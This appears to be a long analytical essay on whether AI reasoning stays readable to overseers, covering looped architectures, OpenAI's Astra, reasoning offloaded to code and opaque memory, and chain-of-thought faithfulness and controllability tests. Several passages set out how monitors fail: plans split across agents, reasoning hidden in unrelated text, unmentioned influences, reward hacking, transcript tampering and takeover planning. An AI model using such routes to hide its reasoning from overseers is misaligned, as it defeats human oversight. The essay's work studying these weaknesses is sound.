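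Their best model had a billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens, which took about as much compute as training an ordinary model on 600 billion. After further training to follow instructions, it solved 73.1% of school mathematics problems in a test set, compared with 68.4% for an ordinary model trained on the same number of tokens and 70.1% for one trained on a trillion. On a programming test it scored 48.8%, compared with 44.9% and 50.0% for those two ordinary models.

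A developer could also use the extra computation to train a bigger ordinary model. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, compared the two options in models with 60 million to 778 million parameters. Feedback increased the training computation per token by 20% to 27%. At a fixed model size with plenty of data, feedback reached the same quality with up to 48% less computation than an ordinary transformer, which had to repeat its data more often. With little data, feedback needed 8% more computation. By their fitted formula, however, an ordinary transformer 20% to 27% larger would always beat the feedback model for the same amount of training computation. The larger model would take more computation to run, so a company with many users might still prefer feedback.

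Most of the gains from looping have come from the first few loops. As Geiping and colleagues gave their 3.5-billion-parameter model more loops, its score on a set of easy science questions rose from 49% to 65%, then 69% and 70%. At its heaviest settings, the model uses as much computation as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. OLMo 2, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters, scored 83% on the same questions, although it had trained on five times as many tokens. Raschka adds that scores on common-sense questions improved little beyond about eight loops, while scores in mathematics and programming improved with more.

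According to Raschka, other developers have settled on fewer loops. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice. Its developers found that a third loop helped a little but wasn't worth the slower and less stable training. Ouro, a 2.6-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 layer passes. *SMELT*, a study from September 2026, tests models with up to 54 billion parameters that run the middle half of their layers twice. These looped models needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training computation than ordinary models of equal size, running cost and memory use. Kahn (2026), in the *Fortune* article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, mentions savings of 50% to 90% but doesn't name the studies behind them.

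The text premise is therefore false if it means that every competitive model must carry all its reasoning forward in words. A weaker version has not been refuted so far, because none of this work shows a large model that reasons for thousands of steps without readable text and outperforms a comparable model that writes out its reasoning.

Ordinary transformers lose much of their advantage over recurrent designs during reinforcement learning, because a model that learns by trying tasks has to generate its attempts one token at a time with either design. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests that recurrent designs become more practical as companies move computation from imitating text to reinforcement learning, and that this may explain why looping has arrived now.

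Feedback would complicate reinforcement learning. Developers often train a model on attempts that a slightly different version produced, and they need to know how likely the current version would have been to produce them. With feedback, they would have to compute the current model's hidden states one token at a time or approximate them. Wang and colleagues propose two approximations but haven't tested either in reinforcement learning.

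Before instruction training, the researchers' model often wrote shorter reasoning when it used the feedback channel. The effect weakened after the model learned from examples written by ordinary models. The researchers suspect that those examples taught it to write everything out again, and that training it on its own attempts might keep the reasoning short. If so, reinforcement learning would weaken the habit that Roger relied on, in which a model uses text because imitation has already taught it how.

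### What is known about Astra's design

In early September 2026, about two days before Astra's release, the technology publication *The Information* reported that the model used a form of recurrent depth similar to that of Geiping and colleagues. It also reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI appeared to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on written reasoning to work out why OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. Several other experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further.

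Pachocki then replied, as described earlier, that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He also promised more details about the architecture.

The statement doesn't say that Astra loops. Kahn writes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping, which goes further than Pachocki's quoted words. Raschka notes that an ordinary transformer with twice as many layers would also fit the statement, though he thinks looping is highly likely. OpenAI has confirmed a range for the depth, but the claim that Astra loops comes from a news report. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests three or four loops, which is a guess from Pachocki's ratio.

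If the ratio is right, Astra is far from the designs that reason for thousands of steps without text. But Redwood Research thinks Astra's immediate predecessors at OpenAI may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. At the usual rate of growth, even a doubling in depth takes three to four years.

Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could simply turn up the loops in Astra, and whether the design would make it natural to build a much deeper model next time. He said he would be far less concerned if extra loops brought little benefit. An ordinary transformer's depth is fixed before training, and every added layer makes training more expensive, but a looped model can do most of its training with few loops and then run with more. Geiping and colleagues' model could run 64 loops, although it rarely used that many in training. At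 equal depth, though, a model that runs 32 layers twice is not obviously harder to supervise than one that runs 64 layers once.

### Looping or general ability

Greenblatt also asked whether Astra's silent reasoning had improved faster than the trend. The no-CoT tests indicate that it had, but they don't show why.

Raschka attributes most of Astra's performance to better training methods and data. He doesn't think its shorter chains of thought need a special explanation either, because more capable models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of GPT-5.6 Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and he knows of nobody who considers Sol much harder to interpret for that reason. Redwood Research says the cause of Astra's lower monitorability is unclear, but that greater depth could have contributed significantly.

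A rough calculation suggests that greater depth alone could explain the gap between GPT-5.5's no-CoT time horizon of 3.0 minutes and the adjusted estimate of 18.7 minutes for Astra. In tests of open models, doubling the time horizon took about 1.3 times as many layers. At that rate, twice as many layers would give 2.6 doublings, a roughly sixfold increase, which is about the size of the gap.

The match is weak evidence. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the source of the 1.3 figure, warns of several confounders. Repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Deeper open models also tend to be larger, so the figure may partly reflect general ability rather than depth.

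The kind of improvement might be a better clue to whether Astra uses looping. Raschka describes a 2025 study in which looping barely changed how much a model could memorise but improved its answers to multi-step mathematics problems. Astra's gains only partly fit this pattern. It can follow longer chains of facts than Sol, but it improved little at sudoku, which also requires many dependent steps. If Astra does use loops, OpenAI could test directly whether they explain the gains by varying the number of loops on the same questions, without written reasoning.

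### Disclosure and shorter passes

Astra shows why the depth reports described earlier would need more than one figure. Redwood Research considers the greatest depth a company uses in practice the most important figure, but it also sees value in the greatest depth at which the model could readily run and still perform well. Reporting the second figure would answer Greenblatt's question about increasing the number of loops. Redwood Research also wants companies to say when they train a model on the outputs of a much deeper one.

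Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard, because "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might. He said this would need careful technical specifications and political will. Reports alone wouldn't stop a company from building a deeper model, but they would let competitors and the public know it had.

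Other researchers are trying to make models think less between words. Lanham suggested using fewer layers, but Karthik, Liza and colleagues argue in *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* that a small model would need too much reinforcement learning to match a larger one. They instead let a model stop partway through its layers when the next word is easy to predict. At every fifth layer, a small added component outputs a probability of stopping. The model first learns to stop where its prediction already resembles the one it would make at the final layer. In a second stage, reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and penalises the use of deeper layers, so that the model has to write down intermediate results it might otherwise have computed internally.

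The first stage was tested on a 28-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 50 school mathematics problems. At the preferred setting, the model stopped early on 47% of tokens but skipped only 6.4% of its layers on average, fewer than two out of 28. Another AI model rated the coherence of its output at 7.5 out of 10, down from 8.9. A more aggressive setting skipped 22.4% of the layers, but coherence dropped to 1.1.

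The second stage, which is supposed to move reasoning into the text, was unfinished. Karthik and colleagues acknowledge that the model might learn to write filler that looks like reasoning to gain more passes. The method also lowers only the average depth, not the maximum, because the model can still use all 28 layers for difficult words.

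## Reasoning moved into code, tools and stored memory

A model that can run programs can do long serial work between two tokens without a new architecture. It can write a program, have a computer run it, and read the result. The program and the result are text, so the text premise still holds. But most of the serial steps happen on an ordinary processor, so a supervisor who reads every token still sees almost none of the work.

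In 2022, Luyu Gao and colleagues introduced program-aided language models, which wrote their reasoning for a mathematics problem as Python code and left the calculation to an interpreter. Coding agents now routinely do this. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, alternates between calling a model and running tools, so the model can write code, read the output and write more.

### A billion hashes

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, which scrambles a text into a short string that nobody knows how to predict without doing the calculation. If a user wants a text hashed a billion times, with each result serving as the next input, the model can write a loop of fewer than ten lines to do it. Hashing an input this short takes 64 rounds, and each round starts from the output of the one before, so the program runs 64 billion rounds in sequence. At a million hashes a second, that takes about 17 minutes.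 Even if each layer could do a whole round, the 100-layer example model would have to write 640 million tokens to do the same work.

Nobody reads the loop's intermediate values or needs to, because a programmer can tell from the code exactly what the answer means and can check it by running the loop again. As with the rescaling procedure in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the run has many sequential steps, but none of that computation can be planning.

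A simulation of an epidemic might be just as short, but a reader can't tell from its rules how many people will fall ill. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can even tell from a program's text whether it will ever finish. Reading a program is therefore enough only when any harm would have to be in its instructions, rather than in the results of running it.

Planning can fall on either side of this line. The climber in the earlier example needed to work backward from the end, and that method fits into a short program. The model lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the odds of each result and a score for every ending, and the processor computes the best policy. The long serial reasoning behind the difficulty premise then never appears in the text. But the model has to write down its goals as scores, and these may be the most revealing part of a plan.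 A supervisor could see a high score next to "the auditors miss the transfer" even if they couldn't see why the policy is best.

That depends on the model choosing honest labels. The program would run the same way if the model called that ending "state 41", because a programming language defines what each line does but not its purpose.

### From a short script to a second network

The table grades four things an agent might build. The last column is a judgement.

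| What the agent builds | What a supervisor can read | What goes unread | Is reading enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short script | The whole program and its result | The intermediate values | Usually |
| A large codebase | Any part of it | Most of it, for lack of time | Only for the parts that someone checks |
| A search with a learned scoring function | The search rules and the winning option | Why that option scored highest | Not for the reasons |
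| A second neural network | The training code, the data and the outputs | How the network reaches its outputs | No |

Even if every line of a large codebase is clear, one person reading an assumed 300 lines an hour would need 1,000 hours to read 300,000 lines. The code may also become harder to follow. In a 2023 discussion of language model agents, one commenter predicted that models trained end to end on whole tasks would write less readable code for the parts of those tasks.

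One example of a search with a learned scoring function is a program that generates 10,000 versions of a sales letter and keeps the one rated highest by a small neural network trained on customers' past replies. A supervisor can read the program in a minute, and can read the winning letter too. But if the letter works by exploiting lonely people, the preference for such letters is in the network's weights and need not appear in the program or the agent's chain of thought.

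An agent can also train a much larger network, using a script that might be 200 lines long and produce a billion learned numbers. If the agent chose a recurrent design, the limit on serial steps in its own forward pass wouldn't apply to the new network. Redwood Research expects models to write more and more of the code that trains other models, and doesn't count this as extra depth as long as the influence passes through text. For example, a model could write code that searches for a "steering vector", a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal state, but feeding its own internal state directly into that vector would count. Passing the influence through text keeps the agent's instructions readable, though it doesn't make the finished network easier to understand.

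### Where the measured system ends

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat neural networks as one large circuit when the outputs of each feed into the next. An ordinary program doesn't obviously fit this scheme, because it isn't a neural network.

Redwood Research explicitly counts an agent's memories and summaries as part of the system, along with all the members of a group of communicating agents. It counts a computer or person that the model reaches through tool calls as outside the system, so the billion hashes add nothing to the model's depth.

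There is a good case for leaving the computer out of the depth measurement. Counting it would give every model with a Python interpreter a depth of at least 64 billion, because of the hash loop. The figure would then no longer distinguish an ordinary transformer from one that feeds its internal state back for thousands of steps, so a company couldn't use it to compare the two designs.

A supervisor instead wants to know how much the agent can work out without anyone reading it, and the agent has a computer to work with. Someone judging whether an accountant could hide a fraud would assume the accountant had a spreadsheet. Leaving tools out of the total could also tempt a company to put a deep recurrent network behind a tool call so that it wouldn't be counted. Redwood Research would probably object, since it counts groups of agents as one system, but somebody would still have to decide whether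 the network was a tool or another agent.

One compromise would be to count a tool's run only if it uses learned numbers. Redwood Research reasons this way when it dismisses DeepSeek's rescaling procedure. This rule would exclude the hash loop but include the letter search and the second network. It would also exclude a planning program with hand-written scores, which can find a harmful plan without using learned numbers. A depth figure for an agent that runs code should therefore come with a description of what its tools can compute.

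### Notes and stored states

A model can read only a limited length of text at once, called its context window, so an agent on a long job has to carry results from one window to the next. If it does this in ordinary language, its opaque depth stays the same by the measures in both depth papers, because a person can read each note, even if the agent builds on a thousand of them. The same applies to messages that agents send one another in text.

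Suppose instead that an agent saves a vector from its internal state at the end of each job and loads it at the start of the next. Each job can then build on unread work from the last one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the number of layers, the size of the state and the length of the text then no longer limit the depth. One could still calculate a bound by multiplying the depth of one call by the number of calls. If the example model, with its 9,300 gates, updated such a memory in 10,000 calls, the bound would be 93 million. The researchers expect bounds of this kind to be too high to reassure anyone.

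Redwood Research also counts stored states as depth, but worries less about slow loops than fast ones. It describes an alternative measure that would ignore loops that run only once a day or once a week. At one pass a day, an agent would need almost three years to match the 1,000 silent steps that COCONUT could take in one answer. Ignoring slow loops still looks risky, because one unread step a day may be fast enough for plans that take months, such as gaining control of a company.

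A model's weights can also serve as memory if they are adjusted repeatedly while it works on a single task, as some designs do. Redwood Research counts this as opaque depth, and is more concerned when developers have trained the model to make adjustments that help it later. It doesn't count ordinary training between tasks.

Redwood Research thinks deep recurrent models could take a lot of research to develop, but that connecting them through their internal states might then be very easy. Agents might therefore start exchanging messages that people can't read soon after such models exist.

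Companies mostly describe their current products' memory as notes and summaries. When an agent's context window fills up, the usual solution has been compaction, which replaces the earlier text with a summary. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that each summary can lose details such as why an attempted fix failed. In Codex, Astra can instead keep notes across windows and search the earlier windows for anything the notes left out, including test results. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental setting and planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks. If the notes are ordinary text, as the description suggests, they don't add to Astra's opaque depth. A supervisor with access to the same record would also lose less information than with repeated summaries, but would have more to read.

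Developers who build their own agents can use OpenAI's compaction service, whose output is harder to classify. The service returns an item that carries earlier "state and reasoning" forward and that OpenAI calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". According to documentation quoted in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the service keeps the user's messages word for word and replaces the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning with a single encrypted item. OpenAI's reference pages show the service running with Astra.

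"Opaque" could mean two things here, and a customer can't tell which from the encrypted item. If the item is an encrypted English summary, OpenAI can read it but customers can't, and the depth is unchanged. If it contains internal states, nobody can simply read it, and the depth grows with every compaction that builds on the last.

### When there is too much to read

In 2023, some writers expected systems built from models exchanging English to be easier to supervise than a single large network. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* called such agents "an unusually safe way to build powerful AI systems". Each part does a task that people understand and passes on its result in readable form, so people can see what the system is doing and step in. Such a system would also need less capable models to reach a given level of ability. The essay made an exception for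 systems trained end to end, and for those in which each call to a model is one of the "cogs in the Turing machine". An extreme case of the latter is the transformer that Li and colleagues designed to write out the value of one circuit gate per token, where people can read each 0 or 1 but learn very little from the sequence.

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered agents that keep their observations and plans in a file written in English, like the residents of the simulated town Smallville. They argued that if the model behind such an agent had aims of its own, it could pursue them over a long period only by writing them into the agent's memory, where they "would not be secret". AI systems less capable than the agent could read that memory. In two illustrative calculations, the philosophers lowered the probability that advanced AI escapes human control with catastrophic results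 from about 10% to 1.9% in one and 0.05% in the other.

The argument assumed that the model wouldn't know its outputs were steering an agent, and so would have no reason to mislead anyone. This assumption hardly fits Astra in Codex, which keeps its own notes.

Some people still hope that agents will be easy to inspect, though the hope is now more modest. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists reasons why automating AI research might make that research easier to oversee. AI systems leave logs and chains of thought that make their work easier to audit than the same work by people, and companies can monitor them continuously, which human employees wouldn't accept.

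But someone has to read the logs, and an agent can write them much faster than a person can read. Suppose an agent writes 100 tokens a second, or about 75 words. In a day it produces nearly 6.5 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 432 hours to read them, or 54 eight-hour days. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises this problem against Google DeepMind's argument that its models cannot scheme successfully. It says that people's capacity to review is unlikely to keep up with AI output, and that they may check less as they come to trust the systems.

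Other models can do most of the reading, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggested, but a monitor that judges each message separately can miss a plan divided among several agents. One agent might record when the nightly backups run, another might request access to the storage, and a third might schedule a deletion. Each message is in plain English and could be routine. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, warns that signals may emerge only in aggregate or be spread across a system's components. To detect the plan, a monitor would have to connect these three messages among perhaps millions of others. This is a serious objection to relying on legible parts, but the problem is less damaging than opaque memory because investigators can still go back and read the messages once they know what to look for.

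Overseers can check reasoning in code, tools and stored memory only if the record is intact. Redwood Research notes that models involved in the July attack on Hugging Face had a motive to tamper with their transcripts. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* adds that AI systems may help write the monitors and logging software that later oversee AI, so a scheming model could attack the oversight.

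## Whether text that must be written is text people can read

An intact record doesn't help a supervisor who can't understand it. The other three premises show at most that some information has to pass through tokens, so the readability premise, that tokens mean the same to a person as to the model, needs its own support.

Suppose a model keeps track of five cups by writing down their order after each rearrangement. Five cups can stand in 120 different orders, so the model has to write log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits of information each time. It could write "red, blue, green, white, black", but any 120 distinct tokens would work. If it always wrote "walrus" for one order and "Tuesday" for another, it would track the cups just as well, but a reader without the key would learn almost nothing. Even if the architecture forces a model to write, whether people can read the result depends on how developers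 trained it.

### Legible, faithful and complete

A chain of thought is legible if a person can follow it, faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and complete if it leaves out nothing important. For example, if a model advises a bank on loans, an employee may be able to follow its reasoning about a rejected applicant even though that reasoning leaves out an important factor in the decision.

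- "inc ok, dti > t2, no" is not legible to an employee who doesn't know that t2 is one of the bank's limits on debt, even if this is exactly how the model decided.
- "Her debts are too high" is legible, but it is unfaithful if the model turned her down because of her postcode and would have done so if she had no debts at all.
- "Her debts are too high" is true but incomplete if her debts and her postcode both counted.

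The employee can judge legibility by reading. But the unfaithful chain and the incomplete one have the same wording, and an honest chain might too. To tell them apart, researchers have to change something and see how that affects the answer.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness by how much a model's reasoning improves a second model's predictions of the first model's answers. The second model sees the first model's answer and reasoning in one case, then predicts its answer in a similar case. For example, if the reasoning says an applicant was rejected because of her debts, the second model should expect the first to approve her once the debts are gone.

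Monitorability is separate from faithfulness, because a monitor only has to answer a particular question about the model's behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence for one doesn't establish the other. For example, a monitor may do well on a test only because the final answers reveal the behaviour. If a simple rule applied only to the answers does equally well, the test doesn't show that the reasoning helped.

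Companies publish little that would settle such questions about their own models. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI each report some tests of faithfulness, but they measure and report it differently.

### Hints that models don't mention

In the standard test of faithfulness, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that the answer is, say, C. If the model picks C much more often with the hint, the hint influenced its answer, and a faithful chain of thought should show that influence.

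Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) used hints of this kind. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a line of such work in which a hint or bias strongly influenced the answer but the model rarely mentioned it. Experiments by Lanham and colleagues (2023) also showed models leaving out what drove their predictions.

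Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that the model in these tests could answer without a chain of thought, so it already had an answer and the chain merely rationalised it. On tasks that do require a chain, they expected the chain to reveal what the model was doing. They found that two of Google's Gemini models could not disguise the reasoning they needed for difficult science questions without becoming considerably less accurate. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, called this result good news for monitoring.

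If Emmons and colleagues are right, text that a model must write to do its hard thinking will be mostly readable, and the depth argument needs little further support. Bürger and colleagues tested this directly.

### A necessary chain with something missing

In their main example, a model has to diagnose thyroid disease from a patient's symptoms, laboratory results and personal details. The researchers ran the same case many times with and without one detail, such as the patient's sex. Let p₁ be the share of correct diagnoses when the prompt includes the detail and p₀ the share when it doesn't. Then

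R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the smallest share of the correct answers that the detail must have influenced. With invented numbers, if the model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, R is 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%. At least one in five of the chains behind its correct answers should then mention sex as a factor. If only 2% do, the chains score 2 / 20 = 0.1, where 1 is the most they can score.

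The researchers also looked separately at cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without a chain of thought, so it can't have settled on the correct answer beforehand and then rationalised it. In these cases, the patient's sex still influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and one clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never mentioned either influence.

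A chain of thought can be necessary for one part of a task while another factor affects the answer without being written down. For example, a model may need to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, but then take the patient's age into account in a single forward pass. Bürger and colleagues therefore use four levels instead of asking whether the chain is necessary.

| Level | What the model needs the chain for | Example |
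|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The diagnosis is easy enough to make silently |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model converts the units in writing but allows for age in one pass |
| 2 | Handling the factor that the monitor is looking for | Age slightly biases many of the written steps, so its effect can't be separated from them |
| 3 | Several passes in a row devoted mainly to that factor | The model has to reason at length about age |

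They found influences that went unmentioned at levels 0, 1 and 2. They think Emmons and colleagues very probably tested level 3, which would explain why those chains were so revealing, and they predict that monitoring will work at level 3 if the run of passes is long enough. That is still a hypothesis. Even at level 3, the definition requires only that a model use the passes, so the model need not write about what it uses them for.

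These results come from four open models in the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families, on tasks where nobody was trying to hide anything. Another AI model judged whether each chain mentioned the influence. A doctor who takes a patient's sex into account might not write that down either, but the omission matters to a supervisor because a model could also leave out a factor that it shouldn't be using.

Long plans for a takeover probably belong at level 3, because the model would have to think about the takeover for many passes. A bias against one group of loan applicants could operate at level 1 or 2. So could a decision to underperform that takes only a few inferences, even in the middle of a task that forces the model to write thousands of words about something else. The difficulty premise therefore has to hold for the harmful part of a task, not just for the task as a whole.

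*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) points out that many earlier studies used quiz questions with a planted cue. It concludes that monitors can also be unreliable when the influence is less explicit.

### From o3-mini to Astra

The results were better when researchers looked for cheating instead of subtle influences. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a language model to check the chains of OpenAI's o3-mini for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. The tasks involved programming. Reading the chains could be far more effective than looking only at actions and outputs, and even GPT-4o, a weaker model than o3-mini, could do it. This is good evidence that the chains were legible, though GPT-4o learned from similar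 text and might follow some shorthand that a person could not.

OpenAI then built a broader set of tests, which *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) divides into three types. In the first, researchers make a change, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether it influenced the answer. In the second, the monitor has to identify which steps the model took, for instance on a mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve. In the third, it has to assess the result, for example whether the model cheated on a coding task.

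The g-mean² score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches every real case but scores 0 because it clears no innocent ones.

By this measure, the leading models of late 2025 were fairly monitorable, and longer chains of thought generally revealed more. The researchers also tracked two large reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1, and found no substantial loss of monitorability on average. But on some tasks that the models could solve with less reasoning, the chains got shorter during training and monitorability dropped. In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

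Astra did worse in September, when OpenAI ran these tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. Given only the chain of thought, Sol scored lower on Astra's chains than on its own at most lengths. The difference was especially large at the medium reasoning setting, where Astra's chains were much shorter and more of them were empty or nearly empty.

Most of the decline came from these short chains, which left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. In three of the tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length. This part of the decline counts against the difficulty premise more than the readability premise, because a supervisor has nothing to read if Astra can do a task without writing.

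Two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions, are more troubling for readability. In both, Astra's chains of thought remained less revealing even when they were longer. The testers made a change that shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain appeared unrelated to that change. Bürger and colleagues found the same failure in much smaller models.

OpenAI also noticed a change in wording on coding tasks that a model can complete only by breaking a rule. Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing the constraint, while Astra often presented it as ordinary tidying of the code. OpenAI calls Astra's wording "somewhat more ambiguous and less legible" and doesn't take it as evidence of deliberate concealment. Astra's descriptions are easy to read, but they don't convey that the model broke a rule, so the problem is closer to unfaithfulness than to illegibility.

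Astra's actions and final answers, however, revealed more than Sol's. On some tests this was a real improvement, because Astra more often stated in its answer that it had used a hint. It didn't make up for Astra's less informative chains, since a monitor that could see the chains, actions and answers still generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

### What keeps words near their usual meaning

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict human text, and so learns to write and read "340" with its usual meaning. To give the token a new meaning, the model would have to change how it writes and reads it at the same time, because changing only one would cause mistakes. Ordinary meanings should therefore be fairly stable, even when nobody rewards the model for keeping them.

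Reinforcement learning on results doesn't preserve readable wording, so the wording can drift wherever this doesn't hurt accuracy. If developers also penalise length, training favours dropping any word the model can do without.

Models will probably drop grammar first. In an example that OpenAI published with Astra, GPT-5.5's chain of thought begins: "We need answer multiple choice. Need follow weird instruction." Anyone can still understand this. Private abbreviations would be harder to follow, and a model could develop them through many small changes, none alarming on its own.

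*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* examined methods that teach models to reason in fewer tokens and found that some of this training left faithfulness and monitorability intact, which makes sense if much of a chain of thought is repetition. In other cases, compression made the chains less monitorable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, improved one such model by training it further to write chains that were informative about its answers.

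Companies also have a financial reason to keep chains of thought short. OpenAI's earlier research found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, which a company would have to pay for on each of the millions of requests it answers.

### Control over the chain

A supervisor has more reason to trust a model's chain of thought if the model has little control over what it writes there. OpenAI and several universities therefore measured controllability, which is how often a model manages to follow an instruction about its chain of thought, such as avoiding a certain word or writing only in lower case.

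In March 2026, most models scored below 10% on tests of whether they could follow instructions about how to reason, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it several times. It then wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already" and used the word four more times. Reinforcement learning had reduced models' control over their reasoning more than tenfold.

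Six months later, Astra did not fit this pattern. Longer chains are harder to control, so OpenAI compared chains of similar length, from 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 controlled 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Astra's control increased considerably during reinforcement learning, which had not happened in earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't cause this by rewarding or penalising the chains themselves to any significant degree.

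In one test, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models to think about anything except the question. Astra's chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk, a mug near the window and dust in the air, yet Astra answered correctly. The text is legible but doesn't show how Astra found the answer. However, the question calls for recall, which a model can do without writing. A model might in principle take reasoning that it needs to write down and hide it inside unrelated text, but OpenAI has found no evidence that Astra can.

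Greater control over a chain of thought doesn't prove deception. In some of OpenAI's later trials, models with more control were no more successful at evading monitors. But the rise from 1.7% to 60.9% within a few model generations weakens any argument that people can trust a chain of thought because the model can't shape it.

### OpenAI's explanation of the decline

Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons:

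- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AIs, and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining has made models much more capable without written reasoning.

OpenAI had tried to prevent the first problem from the start. It hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look good to customers. Pachocki reasoned that a model has no direct incentive to conceal anything in its chain of thought if training rewards only the results. But a chain of thought can become unintelligible to readers even without such an incentive, as the drift towards shorthand shows.

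In November, Pachocki and fourteen colleagues published a fuller study, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It distinguishes how well a model can reason without writing its reasoning down from how well it can control what it writes. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improve silent reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

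The finding about reinforcement learning doesn't fit easily with the March study, in which such training sharply reduced control. Evidently the training can increase or reduce control, depending on the model or on how developers carry it out, so a company can't assume that the next training run will have the same effect as the last.

Pretraining may be the harder problem, because companies improve it on purpose. The study measures pretraining by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki treats perplexity as the main measure of progress and reports that its logarithm fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to below 0.8 for recent models. If lower perplexity also lets models do more without writing, a company can't avoid that side effect without giving up some of the progress. According to The Free Press Journal's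 *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki proposed that companies agree not to pass certain limits, based partly on perplexity, until they reach a milestone such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

### Reading internal states instead

Some people hope to avoid these problems by making models put all their computation into words. At a workshop on monitorability in July 2026, a few participants favoured banning recurrent architectures for this reason. An interpretability researcher who attended argued afterwards that the goal is unattainable, because processing the prompt already involves a complex computation, and so does producing each token of a chain of thought. Words can't convey all of that computation, so people who want to know what a model is doing will have to learn to read its internal states.

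He is surely right about *all* computation. Bürger and colleagues agree that a chain that mentioned every influence would amount to a transcript of the forward pass, and they ask only that it mention the main ones, which is all a supervisor needs. But chains also leave out some of the main influences, as happened with the patient's sex, and this strengthens the case for reading internal states.

Other participants were less worried, because current models were not good at writing deceptive reasoning. The researcher thought it odd to rely on this when models were improving so fast. Astra's controllability scores appeared less than two months later. He admitted that, as an interpretability researcher, he could be expected to favour his own field, and he wasn't confident that existing tools would be good enough. The workspace that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude models is one place to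 look, but well-practised behaviour can bypass it.

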